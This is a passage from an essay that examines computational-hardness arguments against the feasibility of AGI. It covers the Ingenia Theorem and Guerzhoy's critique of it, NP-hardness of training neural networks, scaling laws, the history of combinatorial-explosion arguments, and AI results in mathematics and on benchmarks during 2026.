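The left side is the probability that *A* does something human-like in a situation drawn from *D*. The fraction |*B*ₛ|/|*B*| is the probability that a behaviour chosen at random is human-like. If there are eight possible behaviours and a person might show two of them, this probability is 25%.

Both δ(*n*) and ε(*n*) can be very small, as long as they are "non-negligible", which means that for large *n* they stay above 1/*n*^*d* for some fixed power *d*. Suppose both equal 1/*n*² and situations are 100 bits long. Ingenia's method then has to succeed only once in 10,000 attempts, and success means producing an algorithm that is human-like 25.01% of the time instead of 25%. Van Rooij and colleagues deliberately set this low standard because a proof that meeting it is intractable would also cover every more ambitious goal.

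They also make sure the difficulty does not come from the algorithm itself. Ingenia may consider only polynomial-time algorithms, so the result would hold even if all human thinking could be computed quickly. The programming language must be able to express at least simple neural networks, logical circuits or similar devices. The limit *K* represents the available memory, which Ingenia can increase by buying more.

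### Perfect-vs-Chance

To show that AI-by-Learning is intractable, van Rooij and colleagues compare it with an artificial problem called Perfect-vs-Chance, which has no particular connection to human thought. Here *D* supplies pairs (*x*, *y*), where *x* is a string of *n* bits and *y* is a single bit. The solver can sample from *D*, receives a number *k*, and knows that one of two cases holds:

- **Perfect:** some efficient program of length at most *k* predicts *y* from *x* every time.
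- **Chance:** no program of length at most *k* predicts *y* with a probability above 1/2 + 2^(−*n*^(1−δ)).

In this formula, δ is a constant between 0 and 1, unrelated to the δ(*n*) of AI-by-Learning. If *n* is 100 and δ is 0.1, the term added to 1/2 is about 10⁻¹⁹, so a short program can do almost no better than random guessing.

The solver has to say which case holds. This is hard, even though the cases are so different, because a solver who has tried many programs without success cannot conclude that no program works. A well-encrypted message also looks random to anyone without the key.

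Hirahara (2022), in *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP*, proved that telling such cases apart is NP-hard. The result answered a question that the computer scientist Ko had raised three decades earlier and had shown to be beyond a large family of standard proof techniques. Hirahara's proof uses a kind of one-time encryption in which random functions serve as keys. Random functions have no short descriptions, so a short program cannot contain many of them, and without the right keys it can only guess. The theorem makes Perfect-vs-Chance intractable on the usual assumption that no fast method, even one that uses random choices, solves NP-hard problems.

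### The reduction

Van Rooij and colleagues then argue by contradiction. Suppose that some method *M* solved AI-by-Learning in polynomial time. Someone could use it to solve Perfect-vs-Chance as follows:

1. Treat each string *x* as a situation and each bit *y* as a behaviour, and set *K* = *k*. With two possible behaviours, one of them right, chance is 1/2.
2. Run *M* many times on samples from *D*. Each run produces a program.
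3. Test every program on new samples and keep the most accurate one.
4. Answer "perfect" if this program does non-negligibly better than 1/2, and "chance" otherwise.

In the chance case, no program within the size limit can do noticeably better than 1/2, so the procedure correctly answers "chance". In the perfect case, each run has at least a δ(*n*) probability of finding a good program. When that probability is 1 in 10,000, about 46,000 runs give a 99% chance of at least one success. The tests also need many samples, because an accuracy of 50.01% is hard to distinguish from a coin toss. But the numbers of runs and samples grow only as powers of *n*, so the whole procedure takes polynomial time.

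Since Perfect-vs-Chance is intractable, *M* cannot exist. Van Rooij and colleagues call this conclusion the Ingenia Theorem.

### The size limit

The theorem depends heavily on the limit *K*. In the perfect case of Hirahara's theorem, a simple hidden rule determines *y* by whether the number of 1s in certain positions of *x* is odd or even. Hirahara points out that finding a rule that fits the samples is easy. Each sample gives one equation about which positions count, and Gaussian elimination, a standard method for simultaneous equations, solves these equations. The NP-hard part is deciding whether a short enough program can express a rule that fits.

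A rule of this kind can be written in about *n* bits, with one bit per position to record whether that position counts. If the limit were well above *n*, the solver could find a rule by Gaussian elimination, write it down within the limit and test it on new samples. The rule would do well in the perfect case and no better than chance otherwise, so these instances would be easy. The hard instances must therefore have a limit below about *n* bits, so the program has to be shorter than the description of a single situation.

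AI developers face no such restriction. A large language model is far longer than any text it can take in at once. Van Rooij and colleagues say that engineers who expect to reach AGI assume that their methods will work for larger and larger values of *K*. But Hirahara's theorem gives no reason to think that the problem stays hard when *K* is large, and Hirahara describes a fundamental obstacle to proving NP-hardness for learners that may output any efficient program.

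A defender could fill this gap with a cryptographic assumption. Hirahara notes that if certain cryptographic schemes are assumed to be secure, researchers can show that learning is hard even without a tight size limit. The theorem would then rest on a stronger assumption, but one that many people would accept.

### Decoys

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude from the theorem that every existing AI system must fall short of even Ingenia's low standard. Developers have built each system either by a fast procedure or by stopping a slow one early, and according to the theorem, neither method can solve AI-by-Learning. Van Rooij and colleagues call the resulting systems "decoys". They predict that decoys will make many errors that people would not make, and that more data and larger models will not fix this, because the resources needed become astronomical as situations approach human complexity.

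They cite studies in which AI systems seemed human-like until researchers tested them more strictly, and others in which apparent new abilities turned out to depend on the researchers' choice of metric. They write that anyone who still finds an AI very human-like is "not testing it critically enough". Most of these studies date from 2023 or earlier, and AI systems have improved greatly since then.

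Van Rooij and colleagues also reject the idea of building a mind piece by piece, with separate models for language, reasoning and perception. They argue that each of these capacities is already as open-ended as the whole, since people can talk or reason about almost anything. They also argue that even if engineers could build the pieces quickly, they could not put them together quickly, because doing both would be a fast way to build the whole mind, which the theorem rules out. This second argument is valid, but it assumes the theorem and so gives no additional reason to believe that AGI is infeasible.

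Even if the theorem applied to human behaviour, it would not support all of these conclusions. "Non-negligible" describes what happens as *n* grows without limit and sets no threshold for any particular *n*, so the theorem cannot show that a particular system is a decoy. Intractability also does not imply that the problem requires an astronomical amount of computation at the sizes that matter.

Van Rooij and colleagues also say that AI systems will be wrong in exponentially many situations. That can be true even of a system that handles most situations correctly. If each situation is described by 100 bits, there are about 10³⁰ possible situations, and a program that handled 99% of them correctly would still be wrong in about 10²⁸.

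Another difficulty is that chatbots seem to meet this low standard. Suppose that a behaviour is a typed reply of 20 characters. Hardly any random strings of 20 characters make sense, so the chance level is close to zero, and a chatbot that replied sensibly 1% of the time would easily beat it. Van Rooij and colleagues accept that a method may work in trivially simple situations, but even a one-line question takes several hundred bits to write down, and chatbots answer such questions sensibly far more than 1% of the time.

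### Two meanings of *D*

Guerzhoy replied to the proof in a 2024 preprint. *Computational Brain & Behavior*, which had published the proof, accepted the reply in 2026. Guerzhoy does not dispute Hirahara's theorem but argues that the reduction concerns a different problem from the one Ingenia set out to solve.

In the thought experiment, *D* is the distribution of human situations and behaviours, but in the reduction, *M* receives samples from the *D* of Perfect-vs-Chance, which can be any distribution that a computer can sample in polynomial time. A method that learns human behaviour well might fail completely on these samples. It would then not help solve Perfect-vs-Chance, so it could exist even if Perfect-vs-Chance is intractable.

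The appendix to the proof avoids this problem by requiring *M* to learn "regardless of the distribution". The reduction then works, but AI-by-Learning becomes the problem of learning any pattern that a computer can generate quickly, and is no longer about people. Guerzhoy adds that computer scientists have known since the 1980s that some functions are easy to compute but hard to learn from examples.

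The theorem shows that every fast learning method fails on some distribution, but it does not follow that every fast method fails on the human distribution. Van Rooij and colleagues would need to prove that second claim to show that machine learning cannot produce AGI.

Guerzhoy says that van Rooij and colleagues attach some importance to the fact that a computer can sample *D* quickly. This restriction makes their theorem more relevant than the no-free-lunch theorem, which averages over all functions, most of which have no pattern. If human thought is an efficient computation, human behaviour may well belong to the restricted class. But the class also contains distributions in which *b* is a cryptographic hash of *s*, a scrambled summary that cryptographers design to be unpredictable. Human behaviour is not necessarily as hard to learn as these distributions just because it belongs to the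 same class.

Human behaviour also has a lot of structure that a hash doesn't have. If *b* is a person's move in a chess game, it will almost always obey the rules. If *s* is a photograph, it will have the layered structure of natural images, which random pixels lack. A learner can use regularities like these.

### Bright and dark images

Guerzhoy also argues that the proof, if valid, would rule out something researchers have already done. In 2012, they trained a neural network to classify images well in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. One could replace "human behaviour" with "ImageNet labels" throughout the proof without changing the mathematics, and the proof would then show that learning to classify ImageNet is intractable.

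A defender might answer that the researchers of 2012 somehow succeeded at an intractable task. Guerzhoy regards this as a remote possibility and offers a simpler example to exclude it. Take black-and-white images in which every pixel has a brightness from 0 to 255, and call an image bright if the average is above 128 and dark if it is below. A program only has to add up the pixels and divide by their number. The proof would run like this:

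1. Ingenia can sample images from *D*, each with the correct label, "bright" or "dark".
2. Suppose that some method *M* can learn in polynomial time to label new images slightly better than chance.
3. Run *M* many times on samples from any instance of Perfect-vs-Chance, and keep the program that does best on new samples.
4. The accuracy of this program reveals whether the perfect case or the chance case holds.
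5. Perfect-vs-Chance is intractable, so *M* cannot exist, and no fast method can learn to tell bright images from dark ones.

The conclusion is plainly false. The mistake is the assumption in step 4 that a method for learning about brightness will also find the hidden rule in Perfect-vs-Chance. The original proof relies on the same assumption about a method for learning human behaviour.

Van Rooij and colleagues could reply that sorting images is a narrow task, whereas human cognition is general. Squark made a similar reply about chess and object recognition. The difference is real, but the proof does not use it. The only property of *D* that the proof uses is that a computer can sample it quickly, which is as true of bright and dark images as of human behaviour.

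The switch from human behaviour to arbitrary distributions also undermines the claimed lower bound. Perfect data and a free choice of methods make Ingenia's task easier than that of real engineers, but having to learn every distribution in the class makes it harder, possibly much harder. As Guerzhoy points out, van Rooij and colleagues have not shown that learning an arbitrary distribution is never harder than learning from human data, so their result is not a lower bound on the difficulty of learning from human data.

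The formal problem also leaves out information that real engineers have. Ingenia learns only from examples of what people do. Engineers can also have a program practise tasks that a computer can mark, such as writing code that must pass a test, and the program can improve at them without human examples to copy.

### Repairing the proof

Guerzhoy does not claim to have shown that AGI is learnable, and leaves open whether somebody could repair the proof. A repaired version would have to show that the human distribution itself is hard to learn. This requires a precise definition of "human-like", because a mathematical reduction cannot use a distribution that nobody has defined mathematically. (Guerzhoy allows that researchers could perhaps check such a reduction by experiment instead.)

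The proof might be repaired by arguing that people behave in such varied ways that the human distribution is almost arbitrary. Guerzhoy says that a proof of this would be very interesting, but van Rooij and colleagues do not give one. It is not enough that a computer can sample the human distribution, since a computer can also sample distributions full of ungrammatical strings that people would hardly ever produce.

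Another approach is to look for a part of human behaviour that nobody can learn to predict. People can follow algorithms with pen and paper, so a patient person could compute a cryptographic hash. If the examples contained only the inputs and final results, a learner might never discover the rule.

Guerzhoy doubts that people can carry out arbitrary algorithms in their heads, because working memory is limited. When they work on paper, the intermediate steps they write down are part of their behaviour, and including those steps in the data may make learning easier. Most of the complicated algorithms that people carry out already exist as computer code. If that code is in the training data, the learner may need only to find it and run it.

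One could make the data unlearnable by leaving out crucial information. For example, the data could include messages encrypted with one-time pads, which are secret random keys used only once, but omit the keys. No learner could then predict the encrypted text, but neither could other people, so a machine could match them at every cognitive task and still fail to predict it. Guerzhoy therefore asks for an unlearnable part of human behaviour that is interesting in its own right.

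This repair is even harder because AI-by-Learning sets a low standard: Ingenia's algorithm has to beat chance only slightly, on average over all situations. If 10% of human behaviour were completely unpredictable and the rest were easy to learn, Ingenia would still succeed. To repair the theorem, a defender would have to show that almost all human behaviour is unlearnable.

A repaired proof would also have to account for inductive bias. Guerzhoy says that whether learning from experience works is a fact about this universe, so an argument that it must fail needs evidence about the universe. Such evidence is also needed if, as Wolpert concludes, a method does well when it is aligned with the problems it is applied to. A general theorem about learners cannot rule out a learner whose bias suits human behaviour.

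Children appear to have such a bias. They learn to behave like other people from a limited number of examples, together with a lot of practice, and on the assumption that cognition is computation they do so by computing. A defender might say that children succeed only because they are born with a great deal of structure already in place. But inborn structure of this kind is an inductive bias, and Ingenia may use any method, including one with the same bias. It may be very hard for engineers to find that bias, but this is a different claim from the one that the theorem makes. (Evolution, which members of the same group discussed in a paper of 2020, raises a similar difficulty.)

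### The defence

Van Rooij and colleagues also make an argument against companies and researchers who call AGI inevitable, and it does not depend on the disputed proof. They argue that anyone who says a search is bound to succeed is claiming to have a procedure that will find the object in a realistic time. People who make this claim, they say, should produce the procedure and prove that it works.

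This demand for proof is a fair challenge to anyone who claims certainty, but engineers normally don't have proof in advance that something will work. The researchers who trained a network on ImageNet in 2012 had no proof that it would succeed. Without a proof, engineers may or may not be able to build AGI, whereas the Ingenia Theorem was supposed to show that they cannot do so in any realistic time.

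Van Rooij and colleagues have sometimes stated the theorem more cautiously. Neerlandistiek (2024), a Dutch site about language and literature, reports a talk in which van Rooij presented it as showing that learning a model of human cognition from examples is NP-hard "without additional assumptions on the class of models". This version does not rule out a learner with helpful built-in assumptions, which every practical learner has. The abstract of the journal article, published later that year, omits the qualification and says that creating systems with human-like or human-level cognition is "intrinsically computationally intractable".

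*Combining Psychology with Artificial Intelligence*, a short 2026 review by van Rooij and Guest for *Current Directions in Psychological Science*, presents the theorem as an established result. They write that the sun will die out before anyone creates AGI through machine learning. In a footnote in the preprint, they add that, by the Ingenia Theorem, AI systems cannot predict human performance across all domains, although they may do so on well-circumscribed tasks. That exception would cover ImageNet, but the proof itself does not include it.

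The wording became milder before publication. The preprint said that AI systems "cannot possibly" approximate human cognition in any reliable way, while the published version says they "cannot realistically" do so in any reliable, domain-general way. The newer wording leaves more room for systems that imitate people well in many areas, but van Rooij and Guest still rely on the theorem to rule out general ones.

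Much of the review does not depend on the theorem. In a press release from Radboud University, van Rooij and Guest compare AI models to tide tables, which people used to predict the tides long before they understood what caused them. They argue that a program can likewise predict what people will do without explaining how people think. They may well be right, but a machine could match people at every task and still fail to explain human thought.

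Guerzhoy credits van Rooij and colleagues with stating their argument formally, because this made it possible to find the flaw. As of December 2026, neither that group nor van Rooij and Guest appear to have published a direct reply to the critique, and the preprint of the 2026 review does not cite the critique. A successful reply would have to show where the proof uses a fact about human behaviour that does not also hold for bright and dark images.

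## Problems that are hard in the worst case but solved in practice

The Ingenia Theorem fails as an argument about people because its proof concerns arbitrary distributions. Other hardness theorems don't have this flaw. Computer scientists have proved that training even a tiny neural network is NP-hard, and that no algorithm can decide which mathematical statements have proofs. Yet developers routinely train networks with billions of weights, and in 2026 AI systems proved theorems that mathematicians had tried to prove for decades. A pessimist who relies on a hardness theorem, even a valid one, has to explain what it predicts about the systems people actually build.

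### A network with three nodes

In the late 1980s Blum and Rivest, in *Training a 3-Node Neural Network is NP-Complete*, studied one of the smallest nontrivial neural networks. It takes *n* inputs, each 0 or 1. Two hidden nodes each compute a weighted sum of the inputs and test whether it reaches a threshold. A third node combines their two results in the same way to produce the network's output. The training problem is to decide, given a list of positive and negative examples, whether any choice of weights and thresholds classifies them all correctly. Blum and Rivest proved that this problem is NP-complete, meaning it is NP-hard and also belongs to NP.

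Their proof starts from a puzzle called set splitting, which was already known to be NP-complete. Imagine a teacher who has to divide a class into two teams so that no clique of friends ends up entirely on one team. Blum and Rivest turn any such puzzle into training examples with one input per child:

1. The input with all 0s is a positive example.
2. For each child, the input with a single 1 in that child's place is a negative example.
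3. For each clique, the input with 1s for all its members and 0s elsewhere is a positive example.

Suppose that the output node accepts an input only if both hidden nodes accept it. Then for each child, at least one hidden node must reject that child's example, and the teacher can assign the child to that node's team. If a whole clique were on the first team, the first node would reject each member's example. Since the node only adds up weights, and accepts the input with all 0s, it would also have to reject the clique's example, which is positive. So any weights that fit the examples give the teacher an acceptable division.

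The reverse is also true. Take three children, with one clique of children 1 and 2 and another of children 2 and 3. The teacher can put child 2 on one team and the others on the other. The matching network has one node that says "yes" when −*x*₁ + 3*x*₂ − *x*₃ is above −1/2 and another that says "yes" when 3*x*₁ − *x*₂ + 3*x*₃ is above −1/2. These nodes classify all six examples correctly. (In the full proof, six further examples rule out other settings of the output node.)

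A fast training method that always found suitable weights would therefore solve every set-splitting puzzle quickly, and so every other problem in NP. Judd showed in 1987 that for some networks, finding suitable weights remains NP-complete even if the network only has to get two-thirds of the examples right.

Blum and Rivest took their theorem to imply that step-by-step training methods such as back-propagation, which computes the slopes that gradient descent needs, were likely to run slowly. They also wrote that NP-completeness usually means people can solve only small instances exactly. People have since trained large networks, so it would have been wrong to conclude from this that nobody ever would.

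### Changing the network and the data

The theorem is about a fixed network, and a builder can choose a different one. Blum and Rivest point this out and give an example. In one variant of their network, the output node is on when exactly one of the hidden nodes is on. Training this variant is also NP-complete. But a single node can classify any examples that the variant can, if it receives the product of every pair of inputs along with the original inputs. Linear programming, a standard method, finds this node's weights in polynomial time. With 100 original inputs, the node needs about 5,000 inputs in total, which a computer can easily handle.

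A larger machine can be easier to train than a smaller one. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness* (Blanc, Koch and colleagues, 2025) states that many hardness results about learning hold only because the learner must give its answer in a particular form. For example, it is hard to learn the weights of a single threshold node if they must all be 0 or 1, but easy if they can be any numbers. AI developers have no reason to accept such restrictions. The tight size limit in Hirahara's theorem, on which the Ingenia Theorem depends, is a similar restriction.

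More data can also make a hard problem easy. Blanc and colleagues construct a learning problem in which every useful example contains the same difficult logical puzzle, together with one digit of an encoded version of its solution. A learner with one example knows the puzzle but still has to solve it. A learner with many examples can read off most of the solution. If NP-hard problems have no fast methods, a number of examples proportional to log *n* is too few for any fast learner, whereas a number proportional to *n* is enough. (Blanc and colleagues also derive a much sharper contrast from a version of the exponential time hypothesis, but this version fell with the original in October 2026.)

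None of this proves that a fast method exists for training an AGI. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (Noguer i Alonso and Pacheco Aznar, 2026) concludes from the three-node theorem that the existence of suitable weights is no general reason to expect that anyone can find them, though the theorem does not imply that the training problems people meet in practice are hard. The paper argues that later advances, such as better ways of setting the initial weights, larger datasets and faster hardware, mitigated this barrier without removing it. Pessimists therefore have a reasonable objection to the many people who argue that AGI is feasible by starting from the fact that a suitable program must exist.

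### How much structure is enough

Someone can design a set-splitting puzzle to be as hard as they like, but photographs and sentences have structure. A photograph with a million pixels is a point in a space of a million dimensions, but most points in that space look like static. Real photographs differ in far fewer ways, such as the position of the camera and the direction of the light. According to the manifold hypothesis, real data lie on or near a surface with few dimensions inside a space with many.

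Earlier researchers had shown that when the inputs are unstructured random numbers, a large family of methods that includes gradient descent needs exponential time to learn even some networks with one hidden layer. In *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks under the Manifold Hypothesis*, Kiani, Wang and Weber (2024) prove that the problem can stay exponentially hard even when the inputs lie on a smooth surface with few dimensions and no sharp bends. Their hard cases include a single curve, which has only one dimension but is so long that it winds through exponentially many corners of a high-dimensional cube. A learner with a realistic number of examples never sees most of those corners.

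Learning becomes easy if a realistic number of examples is enough to have one near every point on the surface. The learner can then answer a new question by copying the answer to the nearest example, because the output of a network with moderate weights and few layers cannot differ much between nearby inputs. The number of examples needed depends on the surface's size and, above all, its dimension. If examples are a tenth of a unit apart, covering a line of length 1 takes about 10 of them, a unit square about 100, and a ten-dimensional unit cube about 10 billion.

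Kiani and colleagues believe that real data probably fall between these two cases, with more dimensions in some places than in others. They leave open whether networks can provably learn from such data, so the theory does not yet explain why training works as well as it does. But it does imply that a pessimist would need to show that human behaviour resembles the endlessly winding curve, where what happens in one place does not help predict what happens in the next.

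### The price of a smaller error

Training might work and still cost too much. Developers have measured how the cost grows, using a quantity called loss, which is high when a model predicts text badly and low when it predicts text well. An episode of the podcast CoRecursive reproduces graphs from a 2020 paper by Kaplan and others, *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, in which loss falls as a power law in computation, data and network size. In its simplest form, the law for computation is

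*L* = *a* × *C*^(−*b*),

where *C* is the computation, *a* and *b* are constants, and *L* is the reducible loss. This is the part of the loss that a better model could remove, since no model can predict text perfectly.

Suppose that *b* is 0.05. To halve *L*, a developer must multiply *C* by 2^(1/0.05) = 2²⁰, or about a million. Halving *L* again takes another factor of a million. The cost depends very strongly on the exponent:

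| Exponent *b* | Increase in computation that halves the reducible loss |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1,048,576 times |
| 0.1 | 1,024 times |
| 0.2 | 32 times |
| 0.5 | 4 times |

The steep growth in computation in the top row is not evidence of intractability, because a scaling law describes how much computation it takes to do the same task more accurately, not how the computation grows with the size of the task. The growth is also polynomial, since with an exponent of 0.05 the computation grows as the twentieth power of 1/*L*. If it grew as 2^(1/*L*) instead, reducing the loss from 0.1 to 0.05 would take only 1,024 times as much computation, but reducing it from 0.025 to 0.0125 would take about a trillion times as much.

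A scaling law also describes one way of training, and a better method can beat it. In November 2026 OpenAI published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a record of how well its successive base models predict the company's own code, which they had not seen before. METR, which evaluates AI models, used these figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* to calculate that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025, although standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown. The record covers one company and one kind of text, and a model can predict code well without being generally intelligent. Even so, the record fits poorly with the view that progress must stall because each improvement takes so many more resources than the last.

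### The combinatorial explosion

People have used hardness as an argument against AI for more than fifty years, and mathematics was one of their main examples. In the early 1970s Britain's Science Research Council asked James Lighthill, an applied mathematician from outside the field, to review AI research. In the *Lighthill Report* (1973), by Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, he attributed many of the field's disappointments to a "combinatorial explosion". As a program's store of knowledge grows, the number of ways to group the items grows exponentially. Ten facts form about a thousand groups, and a hundred facts form about 10³⁰. Lighthill reported that in theorem proving this explosion had quickly cancelled out the gains from faster computers.

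Lighthill thought that programs succeeded only if they stored a great deal of human knowledge about the type of problem they were solving. He considered this a serious setback for the more ambitious versions of AI, because the knowledge came from human intelligence. He did not foresee that programs would pick up such knowledge by themselves from large collections of text.

He also applied the argument to speech. He thought the combinatorial explosion made it feasible for a machine to learn to recognise words from many speakers only if the vocabulary was tiny, such as the ten digits. Phones now transcribe ordinary speech. There are as many possible sentences as there were in 1973, but the software has learned which ones people are likely to say.

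The computer scientist Michael Rabin gave the argument a firmer mathematical basis in 1974, as Dean and Naibo (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Inherent Mathematical Difficulty*, recount. Rabin's main example was Presburger arithmetic, which consists of statements about whole numbers that use addition but not multiplication. One such statement is that every whole number is either *y* + *y* or *y* + *y* + 1 for some whole number *y*. There is a procedure that decides whether any statement of this kind is true. But Rabin and Michael Fischer proved that for every such procedure, and every sufficiently large *n*, some statement of length *n* takes more than

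2^(2^(*cn*))

steps, where *c* is a constant. If *c* were 0.1, the formula would give about 4 billion steps for a statement of 50 symbols and about 10³⁰⁸ for one of 100 symbols.

Rabin suggested that even for rather short statements, the shortest proof would "very often, perhaps even almost always" be too long to find. His claim goes well beyond the theorem, which is a worst-case result and does not establish how common statements with such long proofs are, or whether they interest mathematicians.

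### Proof as an inherently difficult problem

Dean and Naibo bring the argument up to date. In outline, it runs as follows:

1. Finding proofs is a central goal of mathematics, and the complexity of deciding whether a statement follows from given axioms is an accurate measure of how difficult this is.
2. That problem is extremely complex. If the axioms are strong enough for ordinary mathematics, no algorithm can solve it for every statement.
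3. Nobody can build a computer that solves arbitrary instances of such a complex problem.
4. Therefore AI will not substantially reduce the difficulty of finding proofs.

Premise 2 follows from theorems that Gödel, Church and Turing proved in the 1930s, and nobody disputes it. The argument also does not imply that human mathematicians cannot prove theorems, which would be the most obvious way for it to prove too much. Dean and Naibo say that finding proofs is hard for computers for essentially the same reason it is hard for people.

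However, this makes it hard to see how the conclusion follows. Even when a task is hard for everyone, some can do it much better than others, just as some marathon runners finish in half the time that others take. The premises do not compare machines with people, or the machines of one decade with those of the next, so they cannot show that AI will make little difference.

Dean and Naibo accept that experience could undermine the argument. They write that it would be highly relevant if automated methods had settled a longstanding open question or seemed about to do so. In 2024 they knew of no high-profile case, so they examined three smaller successes:

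- In the 1990s a program settled the Robbins problem, which asks whether three short axioms are enough to define Boolean algebra, the algebra of true and false. After weeks of failed runs, it found a 13-line derivation in eight days.
- In 2016 a SAT-solver settled whether one can colour the whole numbers red and blue so that no *a*, *b* and *c* with *a*² + *b*² = *c*² all have the same colour. This is possible for the numbers up to 7,824 but not up to 7,825.
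- FunSearch, a system that uses a language model to write and improve small programs, found a set of 512 points in an eight-dimensional grid with no three in a line. The previous record was 496.

Dean and Naibo classify all three methods as brute force, because the programs generated huge numbers of candidates and tested them. They also point out that the results had a simple logical form, in that each program could succeed by finding a single object, such as a derivation or a set of points. The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, is by contrast equivalent to a claim that every whole number has a certain property. A search through the numbers could refute this claim by finding an exception, but could never prove it. Dean and Naibo therefore expected AI's influence on mathematics to be "evolutionary rather than revolutionary".

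"Brute force" is misleading if it suggests that these programs tried everything. In the colouring problem, 3,745 numbers matter, so there are about 10¹¹²⁷ ways to colour them. The solver dealt with them all in a little over four years of processor time, because it could often rule out vast numbers of colourings at once. In the grid problem there are about 10¹⁹⁷⁵ possible sets of points, and FunSearch needed about 2.5 million rounds. SAT is NP-hard, and both search spaces are far larger than the one for Dawkins's phrase. Dean and Naibo notice how little of each space the programs had to examine, and ask whether something about the methods or the problems explains this or whether it was just good luck.

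### Mathematics in 2026

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's AI, Claude, as the newsletter Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, and the next day Lean's community certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. Five days after the release there was also a 76,000-line version, which the mathematician Michael Rubinstein confirmed with separate computer checks. Alpöge guided the approach, but in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* he says Claude pulled far ahead towards the end.

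This is the kind of result that Dean and Naibo said would matter. They could reply that it was brute force, because anyone can look for a proof by listing all possible proofs and checking each one, a possibility they discuss themselves. But listing proofs blindly would be hopeless for one of 76,000 lines, when even a text of 125 characters is far beyond the reach of Levin's method. Claude and Alpöge must have had a great deal of guidance about where to look. If "brute force" is broad enough to include what they did, then calling a method brute force gives us no reason to expect it to fail on famous problems.

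In October 2026, OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 mathematical problems, mostly with a single prompt for each, according to Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI*. The company then posted 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 of the problems, so the evidence does not rest on one proof that might be an exception. Retraction Watch reported that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. The model produced results that OpenAI considered worth posting on only about 9% of the problems. That fits the view that many open problems are very hard, but not the view that AI makes little difference to how fast people can solve them.

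*Quantifying the mathocalypse*, an analysis djbinder posted on LessWrong in December 2026, ranks open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 had been resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, when the most in any single year was four.

In the same analysis, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results and a quarter of human results on the top 300 problems over the past decade. If AI succeeded mainly by generating and testing candidates, they should make up an unusually large share of its results, because that method is well suited to finding counterexamples.

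Premise 2 still holds, since no algorithm decides every mathematical statement. The weak point is the second half of premise 1, because the complexity of deciding arbitrary statements turned out to be a poor measure of how hard it is to settle the ones mathematicians care about. Dean and Naibo anticipated this objection and took it more seriously than the others they considered. They note that the questions people naturally ask might be easier or harder than arbitrary ones, that Rabin had already recognised the problem, and that nobody has developed a general theory of it.

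A defender can still say, correctly, that infinitely many open questions remain and that no machine will ever answer them all. But this would be just as true if AI had answered every question that any mathematician had ever asked, so it does not help predict what AI will achieve.

### Tasks without a proof checker

Mathematics may be an unusually favourable case. Zhao (2026), in *Why Code, Why Now*, sorts learning tasks into five levels by the quality of their feedback. At the bottom level, no observation can distinguish a right answer from a wrong one, so more data never helps. At the top level, which includes formal proof checking, a computer can check every answer immediately and with certainty. Zhao argues that larger models bring predictable progress at the top level but not at lower ones.

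A pessimist could therefore accept the mathematical results and argue that general intelligence also requires many abilities that no program can check. This is a better argument than one from worst-case hardness, because it points to a feature of the tasks themselves. It also implies that progress should be much slower on work that a computer cannot check, which people can test.

Freelance work is a good test because no proof checker can decide whether a client would be happy with a design. The *Remote Labor Index*, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, gives AI agents real projects that clients had paid freelancers to do and measures how often the result is at least as good as the professional's. The best agent at the time succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported scores of 41.3% for Claude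 Fable 5.2 and about 21% for two other leading models.

This rise also seems to conflict with van Rooij and colleagues' prediction that more data and larger models will not fix the errors of AI systems. They can answer that such tests are not critical enough, and they are partly right. The index covers only work people can do remotely, and the best model still failed more than half of the projects. A good finished product is also weak evidence of how a system would behave in an unfamiliar situation.

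The choice of test affects how fast AI seems to improve. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* compares several measures and finds that progress sped up at about the time developers introduced reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. But a measure based on WeirdML V2, a test that gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, shows progress at a steady rate. Epoch AI suggests that developers may not have trained their models for these conditions.

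As a general defence, however, the call for stricter tests has a serious weakness, because its defenders can repeat it after every success. To avoid this, they would have to say in advance what result would change their minds. Their own theorem suggests giving AI systems longer and longer tasks and measuring how much computation it takes to keep the success rate constant. No finite experiment can show what happens as tasks grow without limit. But van Rooij and colleagues also predict that the computation needed will be astronomical at the scale of human life, so a gentle rise up to that scale would count heavily against them.

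Existing data provide a rough test of whether the computation needed grows exponentially with the length of a task. METR measures the length of the tasks that AI models can complete by how long those tasks take people. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post, reports that this length used to double about every seven months, but doubled about every three and a half months for models released in 2024 and 2025. That is roughly a tenfold increase each year. If the computation needed had doubled with every extra hour of task length, going from one-hour tasks to ten-hour tasks would have taken 2⁹ = 512 times as much computation, which a rich company might manage. The next tenfold increase, to 100 hours, would take another 2⁹⁰ (about 10²⁷) times as much, which is more than any company could supply.

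A few more years of the same trend would therefore rule out exponential growth this steep, but not much slower exponential growth, such as a cost that doubles with every extra thousand hours of human work. Even exponential growth need not put AGI out of reach. Hours of human work are also only a rough measure of a task's size in the mathematical sense.

### Hard for any machine

Many lower bounds depend on unproved assumptions, and even well-established assumptions can turn out to be false. The 3SUM problem asks whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. A simple method takes about *n*² steps for a list of *n* numbers, and computer scientists had long assumed that no method could bring the exponent below 2. In October 2026, Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams lowered it to 1.9992 in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*. They also refuted a similar assumption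 about finding the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network, lowering the exponent from 3 to 2.9995. An internal Anthropic model had found the proof, which Alman and Vassilevska Williams simplified and strengthened.

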